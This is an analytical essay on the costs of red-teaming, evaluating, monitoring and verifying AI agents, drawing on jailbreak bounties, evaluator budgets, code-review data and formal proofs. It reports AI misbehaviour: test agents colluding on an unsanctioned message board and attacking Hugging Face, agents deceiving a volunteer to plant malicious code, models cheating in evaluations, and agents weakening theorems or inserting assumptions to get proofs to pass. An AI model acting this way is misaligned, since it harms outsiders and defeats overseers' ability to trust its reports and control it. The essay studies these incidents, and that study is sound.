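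### What a failed attack proves

A red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe system, or it may have stopped too soon. Suppose a flaw takes skilled attackers an average of T hours to find, and they are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they find nothing in H hours is

e^(−H/T).

If finding the flaw takes 1,000 hours on average, a team that works for 40 hours has a 96% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of finding it, the team needs about 3,000 hours. The rule of three applies here too, with hours in place of runs. "Our testers found no serious problems" therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and what access they had.

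Anthropic disclosed enough data in early 2025 to apply the formula. It had offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting a protected model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. That supports a T of at least 1,000 hours. Anthropic then let the public attack a revised version for a week. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying, and one found a universal jailbreak. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests, so the two tests aren't strictly comparable, but the first result didn't rule out a flaw that a slightly larger effort would find.

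The formula also overstates how much the testers accomplish. If they all try the same few tricks, the thousandth hour adds much less than the first.

Two standards, STREAM and AEF-1, could make such disclosures more useful. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, STREAM lists what companies should publish to show how rigorous their evaluations were, though it has concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

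### Prizes and unpaid work

A company that offers a bounty pays only for successful attacks. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's protections against biological misuse. If nobody wins such a prize, the company pays nothing, no matter how many people tried or for how long.

Even when people win, prizes are a poor measure of effort. In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan, with support from AISI, ran a public competition to attack agents built on 22 AI models. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks for a share of $171,800, and more than 60,000 attacks succeeded. The prizes come to about 10 cents an attack, or under $3 for each success. If each attack took one minute, the entrants worked 30,000 hours. Paying them $50 an hour would have cost $1.5 million, nearly nine times the prize pool. Entrants who automated their attacks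 worked less, but they also used computing that isn't counted in the prize pool.

### Evaluators' budgets

Government evaluators have much larger budgets, which also pay for research and standards. AISI has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The British government allotted it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026)), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that exchange rate, AISI's annual £66 million is about $89 million.

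The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its budget is smaller, and published figures differ. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, puts its 2026 allocation at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by institute officials Gates and Szakal, gives $11 million and a request for $28 million in fiscal year 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more, gives an operating budget of $15 million. It estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks the White House has set it, which is three times the 2027 request.

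A budget also doesn't show how much confidence outsiders gain from the work. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A company choosing an agent can't learn from unpublished tests, though officials still may.

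METR is smaller still. In a funding appeal late in 2025, it wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models, so its budget understates what its evaluations cost.

The table lists these sums alongside other disclosed efforts, including OpenAI's use of outside testers on three models. The GPT-4 figures are now only of historical interest.

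| Evaluator or test | Date | Money | People and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (historical) | 2022–23 | – | More than 50 outside experts; about six months |
| GPT-4o | March–June 2024 | – | More than 100 outside testers |
| Anthropic's invited testers | Results published early 2025 | Up to $15,000 offered | 183 people; more than 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic's public test | February 2025 | $55,000 paid | 339 people; about 3,700 hours |
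| Gray Swan's agent competition | March–April 2025 | $171,800 in prizes | Nearly 2,000 people |
| ChatGPT agent's biology bounty | July 2025 | $25,000 offered | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | – | More than 400 outside testers; more than 9,000 hours |
| CAISI | Fiscal year 2026 | $10–15 million | – |
| METR | 2026 | $15 million sought | – |
| AISI | 2026 | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff |

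Most rows list either a sum of money or an amount of effort but not both, so few of them can be used to calculate a cost per hour. The money in the two Anthropic rows covers only prizes.

Comparing these budgets with development spending is harder. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, put spending by "the leading global companies" at about £500 billion this year, according to Computer Weekly. AISI's budget is about £1 for every £7,600 of that. The ratio is very crude because technology companies also spend heavily on data centres that serve existing customers. A more useful ratio would divide the cost of testing one model by the cost of developing it, but the table doesn't show what the developer spent on building the model or on testing it, including its own staff and computing.

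### From chat models to agents

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, suggest that testing grew as the models became agents. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o, which was mainly a chat model, in four phases over about four months. Much of their work concerned what it might say, including in its new voice mode. METR also gave it 77 multi-step tasks to test how well it could act by itself.

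ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can use a web browser and fill in forms. Its system card added tests of whether it asks the user before consequential actions, such as purchases, and whether instructions hidden in a web page can take control of it. AISI attacked the agent's protections against biological misuse. GPT-5, released a month later, had about four times as many outside testers as GPT-4o. GPT-5's testers averaged about 22 hours each. OpenAI gave dates for GPT-4o's testing and total hours for GPT-5's, so it isn't clear how much the total hours grew.

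Some of the new tests exist because of autonomy. For example, only a model that can buy things needs a test of whether it asks before buying. But OpenAI had also begun to treat its models as if they might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, which raises criticality even if the model only answers questions. Its GPT-5 announcement mentioned 5,000 hours of red-teaming in a passage about biological risk. The growth from 100 testers to 400 therefore can't be used to measure what autonomy costs.

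The changes in METR's own work are easier to connect to autonomy. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which exposed many cases of cheating, and had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading (METR, *Progress Report* for June to August, 2025). For its first Frontier Risk Report (May 2026), METR asked whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, confidential information from the companies and the attack on Anthropic's monitors, but put little weight on benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small unauthorised operation, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

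Testers sometimes had less time even as the list of tests grew. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testing periods from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, while some testers of o3, a later reasoning model, expected less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

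Automation shortens some of the work, but a full evaluation still takes at least one to two weeks because METR's procedure includes human checks. A tester with less than a week couldn't finish it, no matter how much computing power OpenAI supplied.

### When the test itself does harm

A failed test of an agent can harm outsiders, though it normally harms nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which OpenAI invited.

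Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used about $400,000 of free computing credits, ten times the cost of running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests of nine models. At an assumed $1,500 per person per day, their 18 working days on site would have cost $27,000, about a fifteenth of the computing. These figures leave out the weeks of writing, the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they questioned in depth, and OpenAI's own investigation. The two inquiries produced reports of 91 and 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

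The computing cost so much because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of the reading to AI agents. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, or roughly 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each. Reading them all would take 195,000 hours, or nearly 100 years of full-time work, and cost almost $10 million at $50 an hour.

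Using AI agents for the analysis was far cheaper, but it gave the investigators less confidence in the findings. The agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis, missed a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between datasets in another. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to that model. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. Ruling it out would require paying for checks on the analysis too.

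The $400,000 also paid for only part of an investigation. By agreement with OpenAI, the investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards had worked or how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

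Containment probably cost OpenAI far more than METR's investigation, though the company has published no total. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes pausing a form of training on the company's latest models, moving staff to security and safety work, and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Some costs will recur, because OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

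AISI had a similar incident in the same month. It had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off some safety filters for a hacking exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. Staff stopped the exercise within about an hour of being alerted. AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring, and auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

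Evaluators can't avoid these costs by leaving the safeguards on. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Testing them that way would be safer and cheaper, but it wouldn't show what they could do for an attacker who had removed the safeguards. Restricting internet access can also make a test less realistic.

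Checking the tasks should be cheaper. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were impossible. The 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. An impossible task used to distort only the score, but agents that can act on the internet may look for another way to pass.

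Containment is a cost of autonomy in the sense that the same models couldn't have attacked anyone if a person had approved each action. But poor management added to OpenAI's costs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI was already monitoring models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

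## The cost of human review: an economic model and field data

When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert in June, a person still had to read it and decide what to do. Economists studied the cost of monitoring other people's work long before AI agents existed. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) considers an owner who hires a manager. The owner pays to monitor the manager, and the manager pays to reassure the owner, for instance by providing audited accounts. Some loss still remains because their interests differ. The owner should stop adding monitoring once another dollar of it would prevent less than a dollar of loss.

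*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) showed that checking only some reports can be the best policy. In its model, a lender can learn what a borrower earned only by paying for an audit. Under the best contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only borrowers who report that they can't pay it. Borrowers gain nothing by falsely reporting that they can't pay, because the report triggers an audit. But this works only if the borrower knows when something has gone wrong. An AI agent may pay a forged invoice without realizing it and report success, which would not trigger an audit.

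### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to an economy in which AI agents do much of the work. They argue that this work will become cheap to produce much faster than it becomes cheap to check. For any task,

cost to automate = H / (C × K),

where H reflects how many things someone would have to measure to get the task right, C is computing power, and K is the public and private knowledge an agent can draw on. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. For the check,

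cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is an expert's hourly wage, t is the feedback delay (how long the true outcome takes to appear) and S is the expert's experience. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome without waiting for it. But experienced people also earn more. If one expert has three times the experience of another and four times the wage, the first expert's check costs a third more.

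A company gives a task to agents if automating it costs less than a person's wage. It pays for a check if the check costs less than B, the most the check is worth to the company. These two limits divide all tasks into four zones.

| | Check costs less than B | Check costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: agents do the work and nobody checks it properly |
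| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: people do work that others can afford to check | Pure tacit zone: people do work that nobody can afford to check |

Companies deploy agents in the runaway risk zone because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose an agent saves a company $400 a job, but its mistakes cause an average of $500 of harm per job, of which the company bears $100 and its customers $400. A check that prevents all the harm costs $300 a job. The company gains $300 a job without the check and only $100 with it, so it skips the check. Together, the company and its customers lose $100 on each unchecked job and would gain $100 on each checked one. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, the check would save it $500 a job, so it would buy the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want liability rules that make companies pay for such risks.

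A payments company might give an agent two jobs. One is to match an invoice to a delivery, and the warehouse can confirm within six minutes what arrived. The other is to choose a new supplier, whose reliability becomes clear only after a year, or 2,000 working hours. An expert earns $100 an hour and has twice a novice's experience, so S is 2 for the expert if it is 1 for the novice. The company will pay up to $1,000 to check either job, and the agent does both for a few dollars.

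Under the formula, checking the invoice costs $5 ($100 × 0.1 / 2) and checking the choice of supplier costs $100,000 ($100 × 2,000 / 2). The invoice falls in the safe industrial zone and the choice of supplier in the runaway risk zone. The expert would need 100 times as much experience to bring the supplier check within the budget.

### Paying for the wait

An expert might spend three hours checking a supplier by reading its accounts and calling its other customers, which would cost $300 and fit easily within the budget. The formula puts the job in the runaway risk zone only because it multiplies her wage by the whole delay, even though no expert would spend a year checking one supplier.

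Catalini and colleagues deliberately define verification to include the whole period in which an error could remain undetected and the person who approved the work is answerable for it. Their example is a venture capital partner, who may spend little time checking an investment but is "on the hook" for years.

That risk is real, but a wage is a poor measure of it. A partner with 12 investments waits for all of them at once, so the formula would count the same salary 12 times. The cost of waiting depends on how likely an error is and how much damage it does before anyone notices. A more realistic formula would separate it from the labour:

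cost = w × a + q × D,

where a is the hours spent checking, q is the chance that an error gets through and D is the damage it does before someone finds it. If the expert's three-hour check leaves a 1% chance of a bad supplier who would cost the company $20,000, the total is $500, within the budget. If the damage would be $200,000, the total is $2,300, and the job is back in the runaway risk zone.

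In this version, criticality determines which zone the job falls in. Only the first term is an assurance cost, since the second is the cost of harm. The original cost to verify could therefore rise steeply because errors become slower or more damaging, even if checking takes no more work.

### Checks that count as execution

The model also counts a check as execution, or part of the work itself, once the check becomes measurable. A clerk comparing an invoice with the purchase order is doing verification, but Catalini and colleagues count the same comparison as execution once a program makes it. They treat automated software tests the same way. Human verification is then whatever machines can't yet measure, so the conclusion that people remain the bottleneck is partly true by definition. Even the paper's example of fast feedback, a compiler reporting an error within milliseconds, would count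 as execution under this rule.

Catalini and colleagues want to isolate the unusual cases in which a fixed measure misses what matters. They expect agents to learn to satisfy any such measure without serving its purpose. They point out that a person who can judge one agent's output may not have time to judge the output of a hundred. They expect machines to take over tasks as soon as someone finds a way to measure the results, so they don't treat the human share as permanent.

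These are good reasons for a theory about which work stays with people. But counting automated tests as production makes the theory less useful for predicting a company's assurance cost, which includes those tests. If a company replaced $1 million of human checking with $200,000 of tests, its assurance cost would fall by $800,000. In the model, verification cost would fall by the full $1 million, and the $200,000 would count as a production cost.

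The model gives one reason that human checks could become more expensive over time. People gain experience (S) by working or practising and lose a fixed share of it each year, so in the long run their experience is proportional to how much they practise. If agents take on half of the practical work and nobody replaces the lost practice, S eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues cite 2025 research showing a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but not yet of a shortage of capable reviewers.

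The cost-to-verify formula does not depend on who did the work. If a junior buyer had chosen the supplier, checking the choice would still cost $100,000. Autonomy enters the model when a company decides not to pay for the check and lets the agent's choice stand.

The formula also gives no reason for costs to grow faster than autonomy unless wages rise or experience falls. If an agent works twice as long between checks and its results take twice as long to appear, each check costs twice as much (an exponent b of 1), but the company needs half as many checks for the same amount of work.

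### Longer queues for code review

Software companies have the best records of human review because their tools log every step. A programmer or an agent submits a set of changes called a pull request. A colleague normally reads it and may ask for corrections before anyone merges it into the main program.

A company's spending on these reviews can be misleading. In the table, two companies start from the same position and end up with the same bill.

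| | At first | Changes become harder to review | People review less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Changes reviewed | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Minutes per review | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Total review time | 2,000 minutes | 3,000 minutes | 3,000 minutes |
| Review time per merged change | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |

Both companies spend 50% more. One pays more to check each change, while the other pays half as much per change and merges 150 changes that nobody has read.

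The figures that software companies quote most often seem to support the first explanation. Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, analyzed two years of records from 22,000 developers in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) and found a fivefold increase in median review time. Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports that median review time is 5.4 times as long at high AI adoption as at low adoption, an increase of 441.5%, and that the time to a first review is 156.6% longer.

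These figures probably include a lot of waiting. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, now reports review times to its business customers. Its *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) defines review time as the time from a pull request's creation to its first review. If a change waits three hours for a reviewer who then reads it in five minutes, its review time is about three hours.

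When a team receives 20% more changes to review, the average time from submission to finished review can grow fivefold, even if each change takes no longer to read. Suppose a team can review ten changes a day and receives eight. If arrivals and reading times vary at random, the simplest queueing formula gives an average of 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If the team receives 9.6 changes a day, the average is 1/(10 − 9.6), or 2.5 days.

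Other records also suggest that pull requests queue for review. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* describes data from 4,800 teams in 42 countries. According to the software vendor Larridin, a quarter of the agents' pull requests in that data waited more than 1,055 minutes for a reviewer, while a quarter of those made without an agent waited more than 201 minutes. Nobody is reading the code during that time, so the extra 14 hours delay the work without adding to reviewers' wages.

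Review time also depends on the size of each change. In LinearB's data, the 75th-percentile pull request had 408 lines with AI assistance and 157 without it. At a constant reading speed, the larger one would take 2.6 times as long to review, so review time per pull request can rise even if the code is no harder to check.

In Faros's June 2025 figures, which covered more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily had pull requests that were 154% larger and reviews that took 91% longer. If reviewers had spent all of that time reading, they would have spent roughly 75% as long on each line (1.91/2.54). Some of the time was waiting, so the figures are no evidence that each line took longer to read, and reviewers may have read much faster.

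It is less clear how much code is merged without any review. Faros found that 31% more pull requests were merged without review, which could be a rise in their share or in their number. Suppose 10% were unreviewed before. If their share rose by 31%, about 13% are unreviewed now. But if their number rose by 31% while the total doubled, the unreviewed share fell to about 6.5%. In Sonar's 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers, 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

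Faros reports 54% more bugs per developer and more than three times as many incidents per pull request. Weaker review could explain both increases, but so could worse code or larger changes. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from the rest in other ways.

*Agentic Code Review*, an article that compares four sets of data on reviewers' workloads, argues that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on how much damage it could do. This implies that a company could sensibly leave many of its agents' changes unread if mistakes in them would be cheap and easy to reverse.

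Most of this data doesn't measure the effect of autonomy. If a person must approve every change, an agent that writes the code has no more authority than a junior programmer. The agent gains authority only when its changes can go into the program without approval. To measure the cost of that added authority, analysts would need to compare reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar size and risk, and include the cost of fixing faults later.

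### How users supervise an agent

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, make that choice themselves. By default they must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they use this option, with data from late 2025 and early 2026.

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

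Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Whether that saves time depends on how long users spend watching. Suppose a session has 20 turns of ten actions each. Approving all 200 actions at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes. With automatic approval, interrupting 9% of the turns for three minutes each takes about five minutes. The user therefore saves time only by watching for less than about 11 minutes, and counts of approvals and interruptions don't measure watching time. The higher interruption rate could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks.

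On longer jobs, people check a smaller share of the steps. Anthropic studied the actions of agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of the actions on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

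People can be involved in a smaller share of the steps and still do more work per task. If a simple task takes ten actions and a complex one takes 100, people are involved in about nine actions on the first and 67 on the second. Human involvement per action falls by almost a quarter, while involvement per task grows more than sevenfold. An analyst could therefore report that people supervise complex tasks less or much more, depending on which measure they use.

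The agent also initiates some checks. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This resembles Townsend's contract, in which the borrower's own report triggers an audit. Such stops save money only if they come when the agent is likely to be wrong, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

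Companies could also reserve human checks for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. Reviewing only those would take eight checks per 1,000 actions, if the company could identify them beforehand. But a reversible mistake can still be expensive if nobody notices it for months.

Human supervision can decrease while results improve, because a better agent needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude also classified which sessions had succeeded, so any mistakes it missed could have inflated the measured success rate.

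### Checking work that is partly right

A research plan is much harder to check than a line of code. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had its staff grade agents' work by hand against the standard they apply to employees. In the first round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

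Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, met the employee standard.

Work that meets 65% of the criteria saves a reviewer less than 65% of the effort, because the reviewer has to check all of it to find the 35% that is wrong. If a report has 20 points that each take three minutes to check, and each fault takes 15 minutes to fix, the reviewer spends an hour on checking alone.

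| Criteria met | Checking | Fixing | Total | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60 minutes | 105 minutes | 165 minutes | 36% |
| 80% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 50% |
| 95% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 80% |

As the agent improves, the total falls but the amount of checking doesn't. The company saves the 60 minutes only when it trusts the agent enough to leave some reports unchecked.

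Some faults also take an expert to notice. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the report. Finding the mistake required asking why the runs had failed, the kind of judgement that Catalini and colleagues expect to remain scarce.

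Hong and colleagues report that Epoch's staff removed one task, making basic charts, from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt. A colleague can quickly see whether a basic chart is right, and little depends on it. Agents did worst on open-ended work, which is also slower to check. If companies automate the easily checked tasks first, the average cost of checking an agent's work will rise as they move on to the rest, even if the agents' authority over each task stays the same.

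Employees' work needs review too. If Epoch would spend 40 minutes reviewing a person's report, only 20 of the 60 minutes spent checking an agent's report are extra. Fixing the faults is part of producing the report, so a company should compare the time this takes with the hours a person would have spent writing it.

### Reading 45 times as much code

Anthropic's engineers show how far human review can lag behind production. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026), each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. It also says engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

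Anthropic's engineers can't be reviewing code as they did in 2024. An engineer who spent 30 minutes a day reading colleagues' code that year would need 22.5 hours a day to read 45 times as much at the same speed. Even someone who spent only ten minutes would need 7.5 hours. Unless the engineers barely reviewed code in 2024, they now read much of it faster or leave it to automated tests and reviewers.

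This is the clearest sign that human review per unit of work is falling, and the 2025 calculation per line points the same way. But a line of code may be a poor unit, because agents can write long, repetitive programs that need little attention per line, and a reviewer may learn more from the design or the test results. The figures show that people read less of each program, but they don't measure how many more faults people miss as a result. A company could measure this by planting faults in its agents' code and counting how many its reviewers miss.

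Anthropic's payroll wouldn't show the change either. An engineer who switches from writing code all day to reviewing it earns the same salary, which the company may still record as a software development cost.

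## Trials of cheaper ways to verify

When agents write more code than engineers can read, a company can look for checks that need less reading. Better tools have made some aircraft software tests cheaper, and smaller test sets cut the cost of ranking agents by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Researchers report much larger savings from machine-checked proofs and from simulations that focus on dangerous situations. Companies can also have AI models review each other's work, or reuse existing evidence.

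### Machine-checked proof

A proof can show that software works on every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. To prove that payment software never pays more than the invoiced amount, an engineer writes both the program and that rule in a formal language, then writes out the logical steps showing that the program follows the rule. A program called a proof assistant checks each step. Common ones include Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Somebody still has to read the rule, but nobody has to read the steps once the proof assistant has accepted them.

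seL4, an operating-system kernel, is the usual benchmark for how much work such proofs take. A kernel is the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. The total was $362 a line. With those tools in place, Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, or $127 a line. A standard cost model predicted half that effort for writing seL4 with no assurance.

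For years AI did little to reduce this effort. Rango, a 2025 system, proved 32% of the 10,396 theorems in its benchmark. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small specialised model proved 52% of the seL4 theorems tested. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general reasoning models that couldn't use one of seL4's specialised proof commands correctly, even after several rounds of error messages.

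Results improved sharply during 2026. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), Kan, Kan and Ertel removed the proofs of 4,257 lemmas, or small theorems, from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proved all of them again in about 380 hours of model time, 79% on the first attempt. An expert who spent only an hour on each would need about two years. But people had already done the hard job of dividing the theory into lemmas and stating each one.

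*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest cost figures. The system it describes sends easy steps to ordinary software and uses the AI model only for hard ones. The table shows the system's results with GPT-5.6-Terra and counts only the cost of successful proofs.

| Test set | Proved | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|
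| CLEVER (single functions) | 161 of 161 | $0.62 |
| VERINA (single functions) | 189 of 189 | $1.30 |
| AlgoVeri (single functions) | 69 of 77 | $1.08 |
| NTP4VC (conditions from larger programs) | 268 of 300 | $0.90 |

Failures can cost more than successes. The system could spend up to $30 on each problem, so the eight AlgoVeri failures might have cost as much as $240, compared with $75 for the 69 proofs. Cost also depends on the agent's design. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), one agent solved all 100 software tasks for $118, while another, running on a different model, solved 86 for $2,011.

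Whole programs are much harder to verify than single functions because their parts share definitions and depend on one another. Yao and colleagues' system verified at most 26 of 43 small code repositories, while ordinary coding agents verified at most three.

### A kernel proved in 102 days

Experts who direct the agents can get further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took the two of them 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented cloud machines. They also found 11 bugs in xv6.

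If both researchers worked full-time throughout, they spent 0.56 person-years, about 1/37 of the effort behind seL4's proof. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, their time cost $112,000, or $17 per line of the kernel. The subscription fees probably understate the price of the computing. The agents processed 174 billion input tokens, nearly all stored from earlier requests. At an assumed 50 cents per million, the stored tokens alone would have cost $86,000, bringing the total to about $30 a line. The proof of seL4 cost roughly $327 a line, not adjusted for inflation.

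The comparison is somewhat biased in AI's favor because Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on Iris, which other researchers had been developing for a decade, whereas the seL4 team had to make many of its own tools. The theorems also differ. The xv6 theorem covers several processors running at once and the compiled program, which is more than the original seL4 proof covered. But it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, which a later seL4 proof largely does. It also restricts what the system may print without requiring it to print anything, so a kernel that never responded would satisfy it.

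The researchers also had to do much of the thinking. They typed 6,058 prompts, which together had as many words as a long book. The agents were good at filling in proofs but bad at inventing the concepts that kept the proofs manageable. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a result, and the researchers had to discard its work and restate the goal.

The largest saving may be in verifying a system again after it changes. Even a small edit to xv6 moves code around in the compiled program and breaks proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because an added check changed what the code was supposed to do. On seL4, small optimisations that took a day to write took a person another two or three days to verify.

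### Proving the right thing

The proof assistant checks the proof, so people don't have to read it, but they still have to read the theorem and the definitions it relies on. For the final theorem about xv6, those definitions take up 4,627 lines, not counting a standard model of the processor. That is far less than the 1.27 million lines the agents wrote, but still 70% as long as the kernel.

Mistakes in those definitions can make a proof worthless. The agents once proved that xv6's files would survive a power failure, but the theorem assumed that the machine restarted with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. Another time, an agent couldn't prove a property because the kernel had a bug, so it added the property as an assumption. An automatic report of the proof's assumptions revealed this. Yao and colleagues also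 saw coding agents weaken or rewrite theorems that they couldn't prove.

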